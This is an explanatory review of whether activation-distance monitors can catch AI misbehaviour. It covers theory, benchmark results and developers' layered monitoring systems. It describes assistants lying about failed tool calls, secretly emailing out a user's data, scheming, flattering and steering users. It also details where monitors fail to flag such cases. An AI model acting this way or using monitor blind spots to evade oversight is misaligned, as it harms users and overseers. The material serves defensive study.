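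Results on the harmful-request benchmarks in *Trust The Typical* support this. Besides T3, Ganguly and colleagues applied plain kNN and Mahalanobis scores to text embeddings. All figures below are AUROCs.

| Benchmark | T3, Gaussian mixture | T3, support vector machine | Plain kNN | Plain Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 0.968 | 0.958 | 0.425 | 0.272 |
| BeaverTails | 0.728 | 0.608 | 0.221 | 0.252 |
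| HarmBench | 0.758 | 0.810 | 0.560 | 0.415 |
| JailbreakBench | 0.759 | 0.862 | 0.672 | 0.536 |
| MaliciousInstruct | 0.828 | 0.759 | 0.379 | 0.224 |
| XSTest | 0.679 | 0.580 | 0.450 | 0.229 |

An AUROC below 0.5 means that harmful requests tended to score as more ordinary than safe ones. Both plain scores fell below 0.5 on four of the six benchmarks. With the Mahalanobis distance on MaliciousInstruct, a random harmful request was closer to the reference set than a random safe one 78% of the time. This is probably because these benchmarks consist largely of short, plainly worded requests, while the safe prompts vary far more in length and subject.

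T3 did much better, perhaps because its density model can also flag prompts that are too close to the reference set. Its best result was on AdvBench, whose requests are very similar to one another and so would produce the small balls described above. It was weak on XSTest and BeaverTails, and at least one classifier trained on examples labelled for harm had a higher AUROC than both versions of T3 on four of the six benchmarks.

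Disguising a harmful request can make it easier to detect. Ganguly and colleagues tested T3 on 46 harmful requests that other researchers had reworded to resemble students' questions, and it distinguished them from safe prompts with an AUROC of 0.98. They suggest that the rewording left unusual traces in how the intent was expressed. However, all 46 requests came from one rewording method and all the safe prompts from one collection, so T3 may have detected the style of the rewording rather than the harmful intent.

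The premise is weaker still when the harm comes from the model. In an example from Feng and colleagues, an assistant lies about a failed software call. The user's prompt in such a case may be routine, so a monitor could detect the lie only from the response or the activations that produced it.

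## The case that distance between activations is the wrong measure

A monitor that reads the activations behind a false answer can catch the falsehood only if those activations are far from the stored ones. Several groups of researchers argue that there is no general reason to expect them to be. Most of their objections would still hold if the defender had unlimited examples of acceptable use and a well-placed threshold.

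### What a layer throws away

A monitor cannot recover a distinction that the network has discarded. This loss is called feature collapse, a term from *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network* (van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues, 2020). The paper illustrates the cause using inputs with two coordinates, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The label is the sign of $x_1$, apart from occasional noise, so the best possible classifier ignores $x_2$.

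Suppose the network learns the map $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1$. The input (1, 1000) is about a thousand standard deviations away from anything in the training data, yet it has the same activation as the ordinary input (1, 0):

$$\lVert f(1, 1000) - f(1, 0) \rVert = |1 - 1| = 0 .$$

A reference-set monitor computes its score from the activations alone, so $S(x) = g(f(x))$, where $f(x)$ is the activations and $g$ is the scoring rule. If $f$ maps a harmful case and an acceptable one to the same point, they get the same score whatever $g$ is. Changing $k$, the bandwidth or the covariance can't help, and neither can adding reference examples. A probe would do no better, since it reads the same activations. This is therefore an objection to relying on that layer rather than to distance in particular. Distance is at a disadvantage to a probe when the network has shrunk the difference without removing it,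 because a probe can learn from labelled examples to magnify it.

Collapse can improve accuracy, as van Amersfoort and colleagues point out, so ordinary training does nothing to prevent it. They also concede that ignoring a coordinate is sometimes right. The model should ignore $x_2$ if it is the temperature on the surface of a distant planet, but if it is a medical measurement, a doctor would want to know that it is wildly abnormal. The training data could look the same in both cases.

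One reply is that other layers may keep what this one drops. Postels, Blum and colleagues (2020), in *The Hidden Uncertainty in a Neural Network's Activations*, give it a formal basis. Each layer computes its activations from those of the layer before, so information about the input can fall with depth but never rise. In terms of entropy $H$, a measure of how much information a quantity carries,

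$$H(x) \ge H(z_0) \ge H(z_1) \ge \dots ,$$

where $z_0, z_1, \dots$ are the activations of successive layers. In their experiments, density estimates from shallow layers were indeed more likely than those from deep layers to flag new data as out-of-distribution. This has a price, since a shallow layer also keeps the temperature on the distant planet, and reading it can turn missed cases into false alarms. Nor is an earlier layer always free of the problem. *Probabilistic Skip Connections for Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) relates feature collapse to neural collapse, in which a classifier gives all inputs of one class nearly the same activations. Researchers first observed neural collapse in the second-to-last layer, but they have since found it in intermediate layers too.

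Another option is to train the network so that it cannot discard so much. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) describes the Mahalanobis method of Lee and colleagues as vulnerable to feature collapse because they put no constraints on the network. Its remedy is to make the network approximately bi-Lipschitz, which means that distances between activations stay within fixed multiples of distances between inputs:

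$$L_1\, d(x, x') \le \lVert f(x) - f(x') \rVert \le L_2\, d(x, x'), \qquad L_1 > 0 .$$

The lower bound rules out collapse. Van Amersfoort and colleagues used a looser method, a training penalty that keeps the overall slope of the network's response near 1. It worked well in their experiments, but they admit that collapse remains mathematically possible. For example, the toy map has a slope of exactly 1 along the first coordinate and 0 along the second, and a penalty on the overall slope would accept it. Both methods also require retraining, and for text it is unclear which distance between inputs the network should preserve.

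### Language models keep differences, but some are tiny

Complete collapse does not seem to happen in language models. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that if a standard model starts from random weights and learns by gradient descent, then with probability one, any two different prompts have different activations at the last token. They also compared every pair among 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, and found no two prompts with the same activations in any model or layer they tested. In Llama 3.1 8B, the closest pair was 0.001 apart in the first layer, 0.129 in the middle one and 0.620 in the last.

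This answers the strict form of the objection, but a monitor also needs the difference to be large enough to detect. Suppose the toy network scales the second coordinate down a millionfold instead of dropping it, so that $f(x_1, x_2) = (x_1,\ 10^{-6} x_2)$. No two inputs collide, but (1, 1000) is now only 0.001 away from (1, 0), and a kNN score would miss it. The Mahalanobis distance divides by the reference set's spread in that direction, which is equally tiny, so it would catch the input unless covariance shrinkage has inflated that spread.

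Rounding can also erase small differences. Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024) proved in *Transformers need glasses!* that some pairs of different sequences have last-token activations that get arbitrarily close as the sequences get longer. For example, this happens when one sequence is the other with its last token repeated, provided that information about position fades with distance. Beyond some length, the difference is too small for the model's number format to represent, so the model can't respond differently to the two sequences. Barbero and colleagues think this helps explain why Gemini 1.5, when asked for the last digit of a row of ones ending in a zero, began to answer "one" once the row was about 300 digits long. The two theorems are compatible, since a distance can be greater than zero and still be lost to rounding.

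### A density depends on its coordinates

Even if a layer keeps every distinction large enough to detect, what counts as rare still depends on how the network arranges its activations. Le Lan and Dinh (2020) make this argument in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* for an ideal monitor that knows the true probability density of acceptable cases.

Let each acceptable case be a number $x$ between 0 and 1, with density $p(x) = 2x$. The density is 0.2 at $x = 0.1$ and 1.8 at $x = 0.9$, nine times as high, so a density monitor treats 0.1 as the more suspicious value. Now record the same cases as $u = x^2$. This loses nothing, because $x = \sqrt{u}$. The new density is the old one divided by the rate at which $u$ changes with $x$:

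$$p_U(u) = \frac{p_X(x)}{|du/dx|} = \frac{2x}{2x} = 1 .$$

Every case now has density 1, so the monitor cannot rank them. The probabilities have not changed. A case still falls between $x = 0.1$ and $x = 0.2$ with probability 0.03, which is the length of the same interval in the new units, from 0.01 to 0.04. Recording the cases as $x^4$ reverses the original order, because the density becomes $1/(2x^2)$, which is 50 at $x = 0.1$ and about 0.62 at $x = 0.9$.

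Le Lan and Dinh prove this for any number of coordinates. Under mild conditions, a continuous and reversible change of coordinates can give the points almost any pattern of densities. Forcing the activations into a standard shape such as a Gaussian doesn't help, because with two or more coordinates, some change of coordinates swaps a chosen normal point with a chosen outlier and leaves the overall distribution unchanged. Tests based on the typical set, the concept that motivated T3, have the same weakness, because every point is typical when the density is constant.

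The argument rests on a principle of invariance. Le Lan and Dinh hold that, given unlimited data, whether a case is judged anomalous should not depend on the coordinates used to describe it.

Training produces activations that help a network predict the next token or classify a picture, but different activations could give the same outputs. In a simple network, multiplying an activation by 10 and dividing the weights applied to it by 10 often leaves every output unchanged. Suppose the nearest reference example is at (0, 0) and two new cases are at (3, 0) and (0, 1), so their distances from it are 3 and 1. Rescaling the second activation in this way changes the distances to 3 and 10. The network behaves exactly as before, but a kNN monitor now ranks the second case as more suspicious than the first. The Mahalanobis distance is unaffected by this and every other reversible linear change, because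 the covariance changes along with the activations, but nonlinear changes such as $u = x^2$ can affect it.

The statistical case for reference sets relies on a hidden assumption that also depends on the choice of coordinates. Ranking inputs by $p(x)$ alone assumes that harmful inputs are equally likely to turn up anywhere, but inputs spread evenly in one set of coordinates can be uneven in another. If harmful cases are spread evenly over $x$, their density in terms of $u$ is $1/(2x)$, so they crowd together near zero. A ratio of two densities avoids the problem, because changing coordinates divides both by the same factor. The density of acceptable cases over that of harmful ones is $2x/1 = 2x$ in the first coordinates and $1 \div (1/(2x)) = 2x$ in the second. Le Lan and Dinh consider such ratios more promising, but using one requires a second density, which amounts to a guess about what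 anomalies look like.

Defenders of distance can answer that training may well produce coordinates in which distance is meaningful. A text-predicting model has to represent two passages differently if they have different likely continuations, and this plausibly puts passages with similar meanings near one another. The early successes on images suggest that something similar happens in image classifiers. Le Lan and Dinh grant that practitioners rarely alter their inputs in ways that would mislead a density monitor.

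Their principle is also too strict a test of whether a monitor is usable. If a change of coordinates can swap any normal point with any outlier and leave the distribution intact, a method that gave the same results after every such change would have to treat all points alike. Any monitor that works must therefore rely on its coordinates. The argument still means that the builder needs some evidence that inputs with nearby activations in the chosen layer tend to be similarly harmful. Training a model to predict text does not provide that evidence by itself.

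### When detection cannot be learned

Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, ask whether any method could work, whatever score it uses. The method receives labelled examples of familiar cases and none of unfamiliar ones. Fang and colleagues consider a whole collection of situations, each pairing a familiar distribution with an unfamiliar one. Detection is learnable over the collection if some algorithm, as its examples increase, approaches the lowest error that its family of detectors allows, in every situation and at a guaranteed rate. They write the error as

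$$R^{\alpha} = (1-\alpha)\, R^{\text{in}} + \alpha\, R^{\text{out}},$$

where $R^{\text{in}}$ is the error on familiar cases, $R^{\text{out}}$ the error on unfamiliar ones, and $\alpha$ the share of cases that are unfamiliar. The algorithm has no information about $\alpha$, so it has to do well for every value at once.

Overlap between the distributions of familiar and unfamiliar cases makes it impossible to learn the best detector from familiar examples alone. Suppose familiar cases are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and unfamiliar ones from 0.99 to 1.99. A detector that flags everything above 1 raises no false alarms but misses 1% of the unfamiliar cases. One that flags everything above 0.99 misses nothing but wrongly flags 1% of the familiar cases. The higher threshold is better when unfamiliar cases are rare and the lower one when they are common, but familiar examples alone aren't enough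 to determine how common they are. Fang and colleagues prove that such overlap rules out learnability whenever the family of detectors includes some with almost no errors on familiar cases and others with almost none on unfamiliar ones. This condition is easy to meet if detectors only have to flag or accept, because a detector that accepts everything makes no errors on familiar cases and one that flags everything makes none on unfamiliar ones.

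The example also shows how strict the definition is. Detection counts as unlearnable here even though either threshold would be excellent in practice and never more than one percentage point worse than the best choice. Overlap is far more serious when a nurse and a poisoner send the same question, because the unfamiliar intention leaves no trace in the input, and this problem is clear without the theorem.

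Fang and colleagues prove a second impossibility theorem that can hold even when familiar and unfamiliar cases never overlap. It applies if the family of detectors can flag any given point, sets no limit on how many points a detector may accept, and has a finite VC dimension. The VC dimension is the largest number of points that the family can divide into accepted and flagged in every possible way, and it is normally finite for a neural network of fixed size. Roughly, unfamiliar cases could occupy any gap between the familiar ones, and a family with limited flexibility cannot separate every gap from the familiar cases.

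The extended version, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), contains similar theorems for the AUROC, which does not depend on $\alpha$. Learning is difficult here because different unfamiliar distributions require different rankings. Suppose familiar cases are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and unfamiliar ones evenly over the lower half. A detector that flags the lower half has an AUROC of 0.75. If the unfamiliar cases are in the upper half instead, the same detector's AUROC is 0.25.

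Fang and colleagues also prove positive results. If familiar and unfamiliar distributions do not overlap and only finitely many inputs exist, detection is learnable with a large enough network. Texts of limited length meet the finiteness condition, but a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens allows more than $10^{5000}$ texts of 1,000 tokens, so the guarantee is of little practical use. When the number of possible familiar distributions is finite and the inputs are bounded, detection is learnable if and only if one detector can come close to the lowest error both on the familiar cases and on every unfamiliar distribution that might accompany them.

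In the result most relevant to reference-set monitors, Fang and colleagues state that kNN detection approaches the best possible performance as the reference set grows. They assume that every unfamiliar case lies more than some fixed distance $\tau$ from every familiar one, that the familiar classes are themselves learnable, and that the space is compact (closed and bounded). Vectors scaled to length 1, as Sun and colleagues recommend, lie in such a space. With enough examples, practically every familiar case has $k$ neighbours closer than $\tau$, while no unfamiliar case does. The number of examples needed may be enormous, though. Cutting each of 4,096 directions in half produces more than $10^{1200}$ cells, so a realistic reference set can suffice only if actual activations occupy a much smaller region.

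The theory therefore supports kNN monitors when their main assumption is true, but it cannot show that harmful cases are actually far from normal ones. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, consider the existing theory highly pessimistic, given that detection works reasonably well in practice. They distinguish uniform learnability, which roughly requires one sample size to be enough in every situation, from non-uniform learnability, which relaxes this requirement. Several negative results become positive under the weaker definition, and they give algorithms for the learnable cases. The weaker definition seems more natural for someone who runs one monitor on one model, but it does not determine how many examples that monitor needs.

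### Unusual activations, unfamiliar inputs and wrong outputs

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that having activations far from those of familiar inputs is not the same as coming from another distribution, and that training a network only on familiar classes does not make the two coincide. They trained an image classifier on three CIFAR-10 classes: airplanes, cats and trucks. It classified 95% of new pictures from those classes correctly. But its training had not required it to learn the features that distinguish dogs from cats, and when they showed it dogs, the activations overlapped almost entirely with those for cats. The Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from the familiar pictures with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing.

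Three classes are a limited test, so Li and colleagues also studied networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They first trained a linear classifier on activations from both familiar and unfamiliar pictures, as a stand-in for the best any activation monitor could do. On a difficult set of unfamiliar classes, its error stayed above 5% even with a very large network pretrained on internet-scale data. They call this error irreducible, which is too strong, because a classifier with a curved boundary or one using a different layer might do better.

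The Mahalanobis distance did worse than this linear classifier, and much of the gap came from irrelevant directions. Keeping only the principal components that best distinguished the unfamiliar pictures raised its AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the components that worked best for one set of unfamiliar pictures made it worse at detecting others, so someone building a monitor cannot know which components to keep without examples of the anomaly it will face.

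A model that describes familiar pictures better can be worse at detecting unfamiliar ones. Li and colleagues fitted Gaussians to an ImageNet network's activations and gradually moved the covariance matrix towards the identity, much as shrinkage does. As they did so, the Gaussians fitted familiar pictures less and less well, but detection of unfamiliar ones steadily improved. In Kamoi and Kobayashi's CIFAR-10 network, by contrast, detection depended on dividing by the small variances.

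Li and colleagues explain the conflict with two bell curves of equal width, one for familiar cases centred on 0 and one for unfamiliar cases centred on 2. A perfect density model of the familiar cases ranks numbers by their distance from 0, which gives an AUROC of 0.86. Treating higher numbers as more unfamiliar gives 0.92, because a number far below 0 is rare among familiar cases but much rarer among unfamiliar ones.

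The example can also be used to defend density. Ranking by size works only if the defender knows that the unfamiliar cases lie to the right. If they are centred on −2 instead, the AUROC of ranking by size falls to 0.08, while that of the density model stays at 0.86. A defender who does not know where the next harm will appear can use density to cover both sides, with a small loss of accuracy. The loss is larger in thousands of dimensions, because the score must also cover all the directions in which nothing relevant happens.

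An unfamiliar input does not always lead to a wrong output. Li and colleagues note that many users would rather have a model cope with scans from a new hospital than flag them. Postels and colleagues say that whether an input is out-of-distribution does not depend on the model, but a good measure of the model's uncertainty should be high only for those unfamiliar inputs on which the model performs badly. The dogs show the opposite mismatch, because every label the three-class network gives them is wrong, yet their activations look ordinary. Unusual activations can still be useful evidence if bad outputs are more common among them, but that has to be tested, and the answer may differ for each kind of harm.

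### From the general arguments to a particular monitor

None of these arguments proves that a given monitor fails on a given model. Le Lan and Dinh prove that misleading coordinates exist, but they don't prove that training produces them. Fang and colleagues prove that no algorithm succeeds across certain broad collections of situations, but a monitor only has to succeed in the situation where someone uses it.

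When labelled examples of a harm exist, training a probe on them can help show which objection applies. If the probe and the distance score both fail at every layer, the network may have discarded the difference, or the probe may be too simple to find it. If the probe succeeds where the distance score fails, the activations contain the information but the score gives it too little weight. The results of Chen and colleagues seem to fit this second case, since their linear probe clearly beat the Mahalanobis distance on all six language models. Feature collapse cannot explain that gap, because the probe found the difference in the activations.

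## The case for distance as one signal among several

A monitor that detects known harms less well than a probe can still be worth running if it catches some failures that other monitors miss. Feng and colleagues defend distance scores on these grounds. They tested a guard model paired with a distance score on a benchmark they call MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution).

### Failures the monitors had not seen

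Developers train guard models on so much safety data that outsiders can hardly find a kind of harm the data doesn't cover. If researchers invented one, developers would probably train the next generation of guard models on it. Feng and colleagues avoid both problems by training their own guard models on a deliberately narrow dataset that leaves out several known failures.

The dataset contains 85,164 conversations labelled safe or unsafe. The prompts come from hh-rlhf. A language model wrote the responses under instructions to show a given level of harmful intent, and a second model judged how harmful each response was.

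The seven harmful test sets hold about 10,000 conversations. Four of them have prompts unlike those in training:

- **Jailbreaks:** for example, a harmful request written in a simple cipher.
- **False claims about tools:** the assistant reports that a failed software call succeeded, or pretends to have a tool that it lacks.
- **Hidden tool use:** the assistant takes an action nobody requested and conceals it. In one example, a user asks whether 17 is prime, and the assistant also emails out the user's chat log and profile.
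- **Insecure code:** the assistant answers a programming request with code that contains a security hole.

The other three sets pair familiar prompts with unfamiliar responses. In the scheming set, the assistant plans covert harm to the user in its written reasoning. In the sycophancy set, it flatters the user extravagantly, and in the controlling set, it subtly steers the user towards damaging behaviour.

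To check that these failures were new, Feng and colleagues had a language model look for each one in samples of the training data. For four of the seven, it found matches in less than 1% of the guard model's training conversations. The highest figure was 7.8%, for controlling responses. They attribute most of the matches to the language model's mistakes, but the controlling responses, 82.7% of which the guard model caught on its own, may still be less new than the other failures.

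None of the failures involves material new to the underlying language models, Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5, which learned from large text collections before any safety training. Feng and colleagues argue that this matters little, because a guard model learns what counts as unsafe during the later safety training. The low recall on several test sets supports their argument.

### Adding a distance to a guard model's score

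The two scores have very different scales. Mahalanobis distances in these models typically run from 50 to 100, while the guard model's raw outputs are much smaller. Feng and colleagues therefore multiply the distance by a weight $\lambda$ before adding it. If $G(x)$ is the guard model's score for conversation $x$ and $D(x)$ is the distance, the monitor's score is

$$S(x) = G(x) + \lambda D(x) .$$

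They choose the largest $\lambda$ that doesn't reduce recall on familiar kinds of unsafe conversation at a 1% false-alarm rate. This requires harmful examples, but none of the new kinds. In the early image experiments, researchers often tuned the monitor on the same anomalies it then had to detect.

The rule also means that the distance score can't make the monitor worse on the familiar harms used to choose $\lambda$. Evidence that distance helps therefore has to come from the seven new sets, not from the small improvement on the familiar harms (90.8% to 91.3%).

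Another version adds perplexity, a measure of how badly a language model predicts a text. Feng and colleagues trained a model to predict safe conversations and used its average perplexity per token as a second score for unfamiliarity. To combine the scores, they put them on a common scale and average them before multiplying by $\lambda$.

### What the distance score caught

The table gives recall for monitors built on Gemma 2 9B, at a 1% false-alarm rate on familiar safe conversations.

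| Test set | Guard model alone | With Mahalanobis distance | With Mahalanobis distance and perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar kinds of harm | 90.8% | 91.3% | 91.1% |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
| False claims about tools | 0.6% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Hidden tool use | 2.8% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
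| Controlling | 82.7% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
| Average | 38.8% | 44.8% | 45.7% |

The averages include the familiar harms. On the seven new kinds of harm alone, the guard model's recall was 31.3%. Adding the Mahalanobis distance raised it to 38.1%, and adding perplexity as well raised it to 39.2%.

Adding the Mahalanobis distance raised recall on every set. Average recall rose by 2.6 to 7.6 percentage points for all six language models that Feng and colleagues tested. For Gemma 2 9B, jailbreaks and scheming account for about three fifths of the gain on the new harms. Feng and colleagues use a lie about a failed software call to explain why distance should help, but the combined monitor still missed 97% of cases in the set that includes this example.

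Adding perplexity improved detection of some failures and worsened it for others. Perplexity works well when many tokens are surprising, as in a response full of flattery. When the assistant calls the wrong tool, only a few tokens are odd, and they are diluted in the conversation-wide average. Averaging perplexity with the distance then weakens the distance score, which is more useful here. This is probably why recall on hidden tool use fell from 8.5% to 2.2%, below the guard model's own recall.

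The benefit also depends on the threshold. At a false-alarm rate of 0.5%, the Mahalanobis distance added only 1.2 points to average recall, but at 2% it added 12.2. These estimates are rough because so few safe conversations determine each threshold. At 1%, the paper also gives inconsistent results for the guard model with Mahalanobis distance, 44.8% in one place and 43.1% in a separate comparison of false-alarm rates.

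### Which failures lie off the main axis

To understand the uneven gains, Feng and colleagues plotted the principal components of their Qwen2.5 32B guard model's activations on 200 conversations from each test set. The familiar conversations fell mostly along a single line, which they call the safe–unsafe axis. Sycophantic and controlling responses also lay along this line, while insecure code and both kinds of tool deception lay far from it. The farther a set was from the line, the larger the proportional increase in recall from adding the Mahalanobis distance.

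But a proportional increase can be large when a monitor catches very little. In this model, recall on insecure code rose from 0% to 3.2%, which counts as an infinite proportional increase. Recall on false claims about tools rose from 0.6% to 3.6%, and on hidden tool use from 0% to 0.4%. The largest gains in percentage points were on jailbreaks (from 32.0% to 54.2%) and scheming (from 24.8% to 43.4%).

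The plot therefore only partly supports the idea that distance works on whatever looks unfamiliar. A group of conversations can be visibly separate from the training data while almost none of them cross the alarm threshold. The threshold depends on the most unusual 1% of safe conversations, and on both the guard model's score and the distance.

### Larger guard models and broader training

Feng and colleagues report that adding unfamiliarity scores to a guard model helps more than a twentyfold increase in its size. With both scores added, the monitor based on Qwen2.5 1.5B had an average recall of 36.7%, compared with 36.0% for the 32B guard model alone.

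This lead is fragile. On scheming, the small guard model alone caught 35.8%, against 24.8% for the large one. That difference adds 1.4 points to the average, twice the small monitor's lead, and does not come from distance or perplexity. The comparison also reverses with Gemma 2, where the 2B monitor with both scores reached 34.8%, below the 38.8% of the 9B guard model alone. The better argument for distance is that the Mahalanobis distance requires little extra computation, since the guard model has already computed the activations.

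Broader training gave higher average recall than the Mahalanobis distance. Feng and colleagues trained more guard models on the original data plus six of the seven new test sets, and tested each on the seventh. For Gemma 2 9B, recall rose from 37.1% to 81.6% on scheming and from 2.8% to 40.7% on hidden tool use. Average recall over the seven sets was 51.8%, compared with 38.1% for the narrowly trained guard model with the Mahalanobis distance. Broader training had lower recall only on jailbreaks, at 61.2% against 64.7%.

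Some of that improvement comes from similarities between the test sets, since a guard model that has seen one kind of tool deception has an advantage on the other. To separate this effect from the benefit of diversity, Feng and colleagues also trained guard models on one extra set each and counted a case as caught if any of the six relevant models flagged it. Training one model on all six sets did much better than combining the separate models on scheming and hidden tool use, but about the same or worse on most of the others. They conclude that diverse training data can't be relied on by itself.

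However, the comparison is somewhat unfair to diverse training. Each of the six separate models could flag 1% of safe conversations, so together they could flag up to 6%, while the single broadly trained model could flag only 1%. A developer can also combine broad training with a distance score, though the score may add less once the guard model covers more kinds of harm.

### The arithmetic of combining detectors

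What a second detector adds depends on whether it catches the cases that the first one misses. Suppose one detector has recall $r_1$, another has recall $r_2$, and both catch a share $r_{12}$ of harmful cases. If an alarm from either is enough, the combined recall is

$$R = r_1 + r_2 - r_{12} .$$

If two detectors have recalls of 40% and 30% and their misses are independent, 0.4 × 0.3 = 12% of harmful cases are caught by both, so together they catch 40% + 30% − 12% = 58%. The combined recall is 40% if the first detector catches everything that the second does, and 70% if they never catch the same case.

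Similar detectors tend to miss similar inputs. Feng and colleagues trained five guard models and used the highest of the five scores, but average recall was 37.1%, slightly lower than for a single guard model, because the models' outputs were highly correlated. Johnston and colleagues' distance scores had a correlation of 0.97, which suggests that two distance scores can be just as redundant.

Detectors that work differently can still miss the same cases if some harms are hard for both. Suppose half of all harmful cases are easy and half are hard, and each detector catches 80% of the easy ones and none of the hard ones. Each has a recall of 40%. Together they catch at most 50%, because neither detects any hard case, whereas they would catch 64% if their misses were independent across all cases. MOOD's insecure code is close to this situation.

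False alarms add up in the same way. Two detectors that each flag 1% of harmless cases flag almost 2% together if their errors are independent. To keep the combined rate near 1%, each must use a stricter threshold that flags only about 0.5%, which lowers its recall. For the Gemma 2 9B guard model, the stricter threshold reduces average recall from 38.8% to 33.7%. The second detector has to catch about one in thirteen of the cases the guard model now misses to make up the loss.

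Adding the scores can avoid some of this drawback. Suppose the two scores are independent and follow bell curves of equal width, with harmful cases shifted upwards. The detectors with 40% and 30% recall at a 1% false-alarm rate then have 31% and 22% recall at 0.5%. Flagging a case when either detector exceeds its 0.5% threshold catches 46% of harmful cases, with a total false-alarm rate of about 1%. Adding the scores and using a single 1% threshold catches 66%, because the sum also flags cases that fall just short of both separate thresholds.

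The sum does worse than separate thresholds when only one score responds to the harm. If a new kind of failure leaves the first score at its harmless level, the sum catches 15% of cases, while separate thresholds catch 22%. The gap widens if the first score falls below its usual harmless level, because that cancels part of the second. This may help explain the pattern in MOOD. Jailbreaks often contain something that raises the guard model's score, and a distance can push the total over the threshold. A guard model that was never trained on insecure code may score it as very safe, and the distance then has to be large enough to offset that score. Feng and colleagues motivate their monitor as a way to flag a conversation that looks either unsafe or unfamiliar, but separate thresholds would match that idea more closely than their weighted sum.

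### Using a cheap score to select cases for a costly check

Detectors can also work in sequence, with a cheap score selecting the cases that a more expensive monitor examines. If their errors are independent, both recall and false-alarm rates multiply:

$$R = r_1 r_2, \qquad F = f_1 f_2 .$$

Suppose a service has a million conversations, of which 100 are harmful. A score that takes little compute flags 70% of the harmful ones and 5% of the rest, so about 50,000 go on to a check that takes more compute. If the check catches 90% of harmful cases and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones, it finds 63 harmful conversations and raises about 500 false alarms. Running the same check on every conversation would find 90, but it would take twenty times as many checks and raise about 10,000 false alarms.

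Anything the first score misses never reaches the more compute-intensive check, so its threshold should be set to flag more conversations. This suits distance scores, which helped more in MOOD at a 2% false-alarm rate than at 1%. An unnecessary check also does less harm than wrongly blocking a user. But distance would work poorly as the only first score, since it can miss familiar harms that look ordinary but that a guard model can catch. A safer design sends a conversation for review if either the guard model or the distance score flags it.

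The reviewer must be able to recognise the unfamiliar harm. If a distance score flags a lie about a failed software call and passes it to a guard model that classifies all such calls as safe, the lie still gets through. The second stage therefore needs a person or a model that can reason about the conversation. It also needs spare capacity because, as MOOD's Swahili conversations suggest, harmless but unfamiliar traffic can overwhelm it.

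Sequences of this kind already work with probes. The research digest *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026* describes work in which combining probes with language-model classifiers greatly reduced the computation needed for monitoring and also lowered the error rate. Running a classifier about as capable as the monitored model on every query can double the computation, whereas a probe adds almost none because the model has already computed its activations. A distance score also adds almost none, but it may not lower the error rate in the same way because, unlike a probe, it doesn't learn from labelled harm.

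### What developers use

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a layered system for monitoring the company's internal use of its models. Activation probes form the lowest layer, followed by a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent, an automated investigation and finally a human response. *Rogue AI agents is surface level monitoring enough*, an essay on LessWrong, describes the lowest layer as classifiers that inspect the model's internal activity at every token it generates and escalate concerning signals. The system follows the tiered design described above, but uses a classifier where a reference-set monitor could go.

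Other companies' recent work also uses different methods. *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, reports probes that detect reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by exploiting flaws in how its work is graded. Goodfire presents the probes as efficient enough for real-time use at scale.

Anthropic has added a check that doesn't read activations directly. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a short instruction, added after each of Claude's responses, that has the model assess the safety of the conversation. This takes little extra compute because the model has already processed the text. With Claude Fable 5 and a 1% false-alarm rate, the method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labelled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. Those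 percentages measure agreement with another classifier, so they don't measure how many harms both miss. Zhang and colleagues also report that since June 2026 self-assessment has uncovered large-scale misuse that other methods had not identified. Feng's team proposes using distance scores to find what other methods miss, but self-assessment does this without a reference set.

No developer appears to have publicly reported using a reference-set monitor in production. This is weak evidence against the method, because companies disclose few details of their safeguards. Developers with large amounts of labelled traffic may get better results from probes, and a distance score would need regular updates as users bring new tasks.

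Demand for some kind of activation monitor may grow. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes OpenAI as saying that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning has become harder to monitor and that the company is investigating alternatives, including activation-based methods.

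## Do harmful cases look unusual in the activations?

A monitor can miss harmful cases even when nobody is trying to evade it, because the activations in those cases may lie among the ordinary ones. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, ran one of the fullest tests of how often this happens, using what it calls "quirky" models. Johnston and colleagues trained these models to answer correctly in some contexts and by a faulty rule in others. The faulty answers are harmless, but they stand in for those of a model that behaves well under the conditions its developers check and differently elsewhere.

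### Models with two ways of answering

The questions have yes-or-no answers and cover arithmetic, geography, science and language. A typical question asks whether Alice thinks a certain city has more than a certain number of inhabitants. The expected answer is the true one if the question names Alice or one of 15 other people, but if it names Bob or one of another 15, the expected answer comes from a rule of thumb that is only sometimes right.

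Johnston and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B this way. Two of the original twelve tasks don't appear in the results by task. EleutherAI explains in a progress report on the project that the models began to overfit on these two tasks before they had learned to treat the two groups of names differently.

The reference set came from the easiest quarter of the questions, while the test cases came from the hardest quarter and included names that were not in the reference set.

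### Scores by task and model

The table gives AUROCs for two of the best methods. The local outlier factor uses only the reference set, while quantum entropy also uses the test cases, without labels showing which are Bob's. Quantum entropy rescales all activations so that the reference set varies equally in every direction, then finds the direction in which the test cases vary most. A case's score combines its Mahalanobis distance with its distance along that direction.

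| Task | Local outlier factor, Mistral | Local outlier factor, Llama | Quantum entropy, Mistral | Quantum entropy, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.999 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Subtraction | 0.999 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
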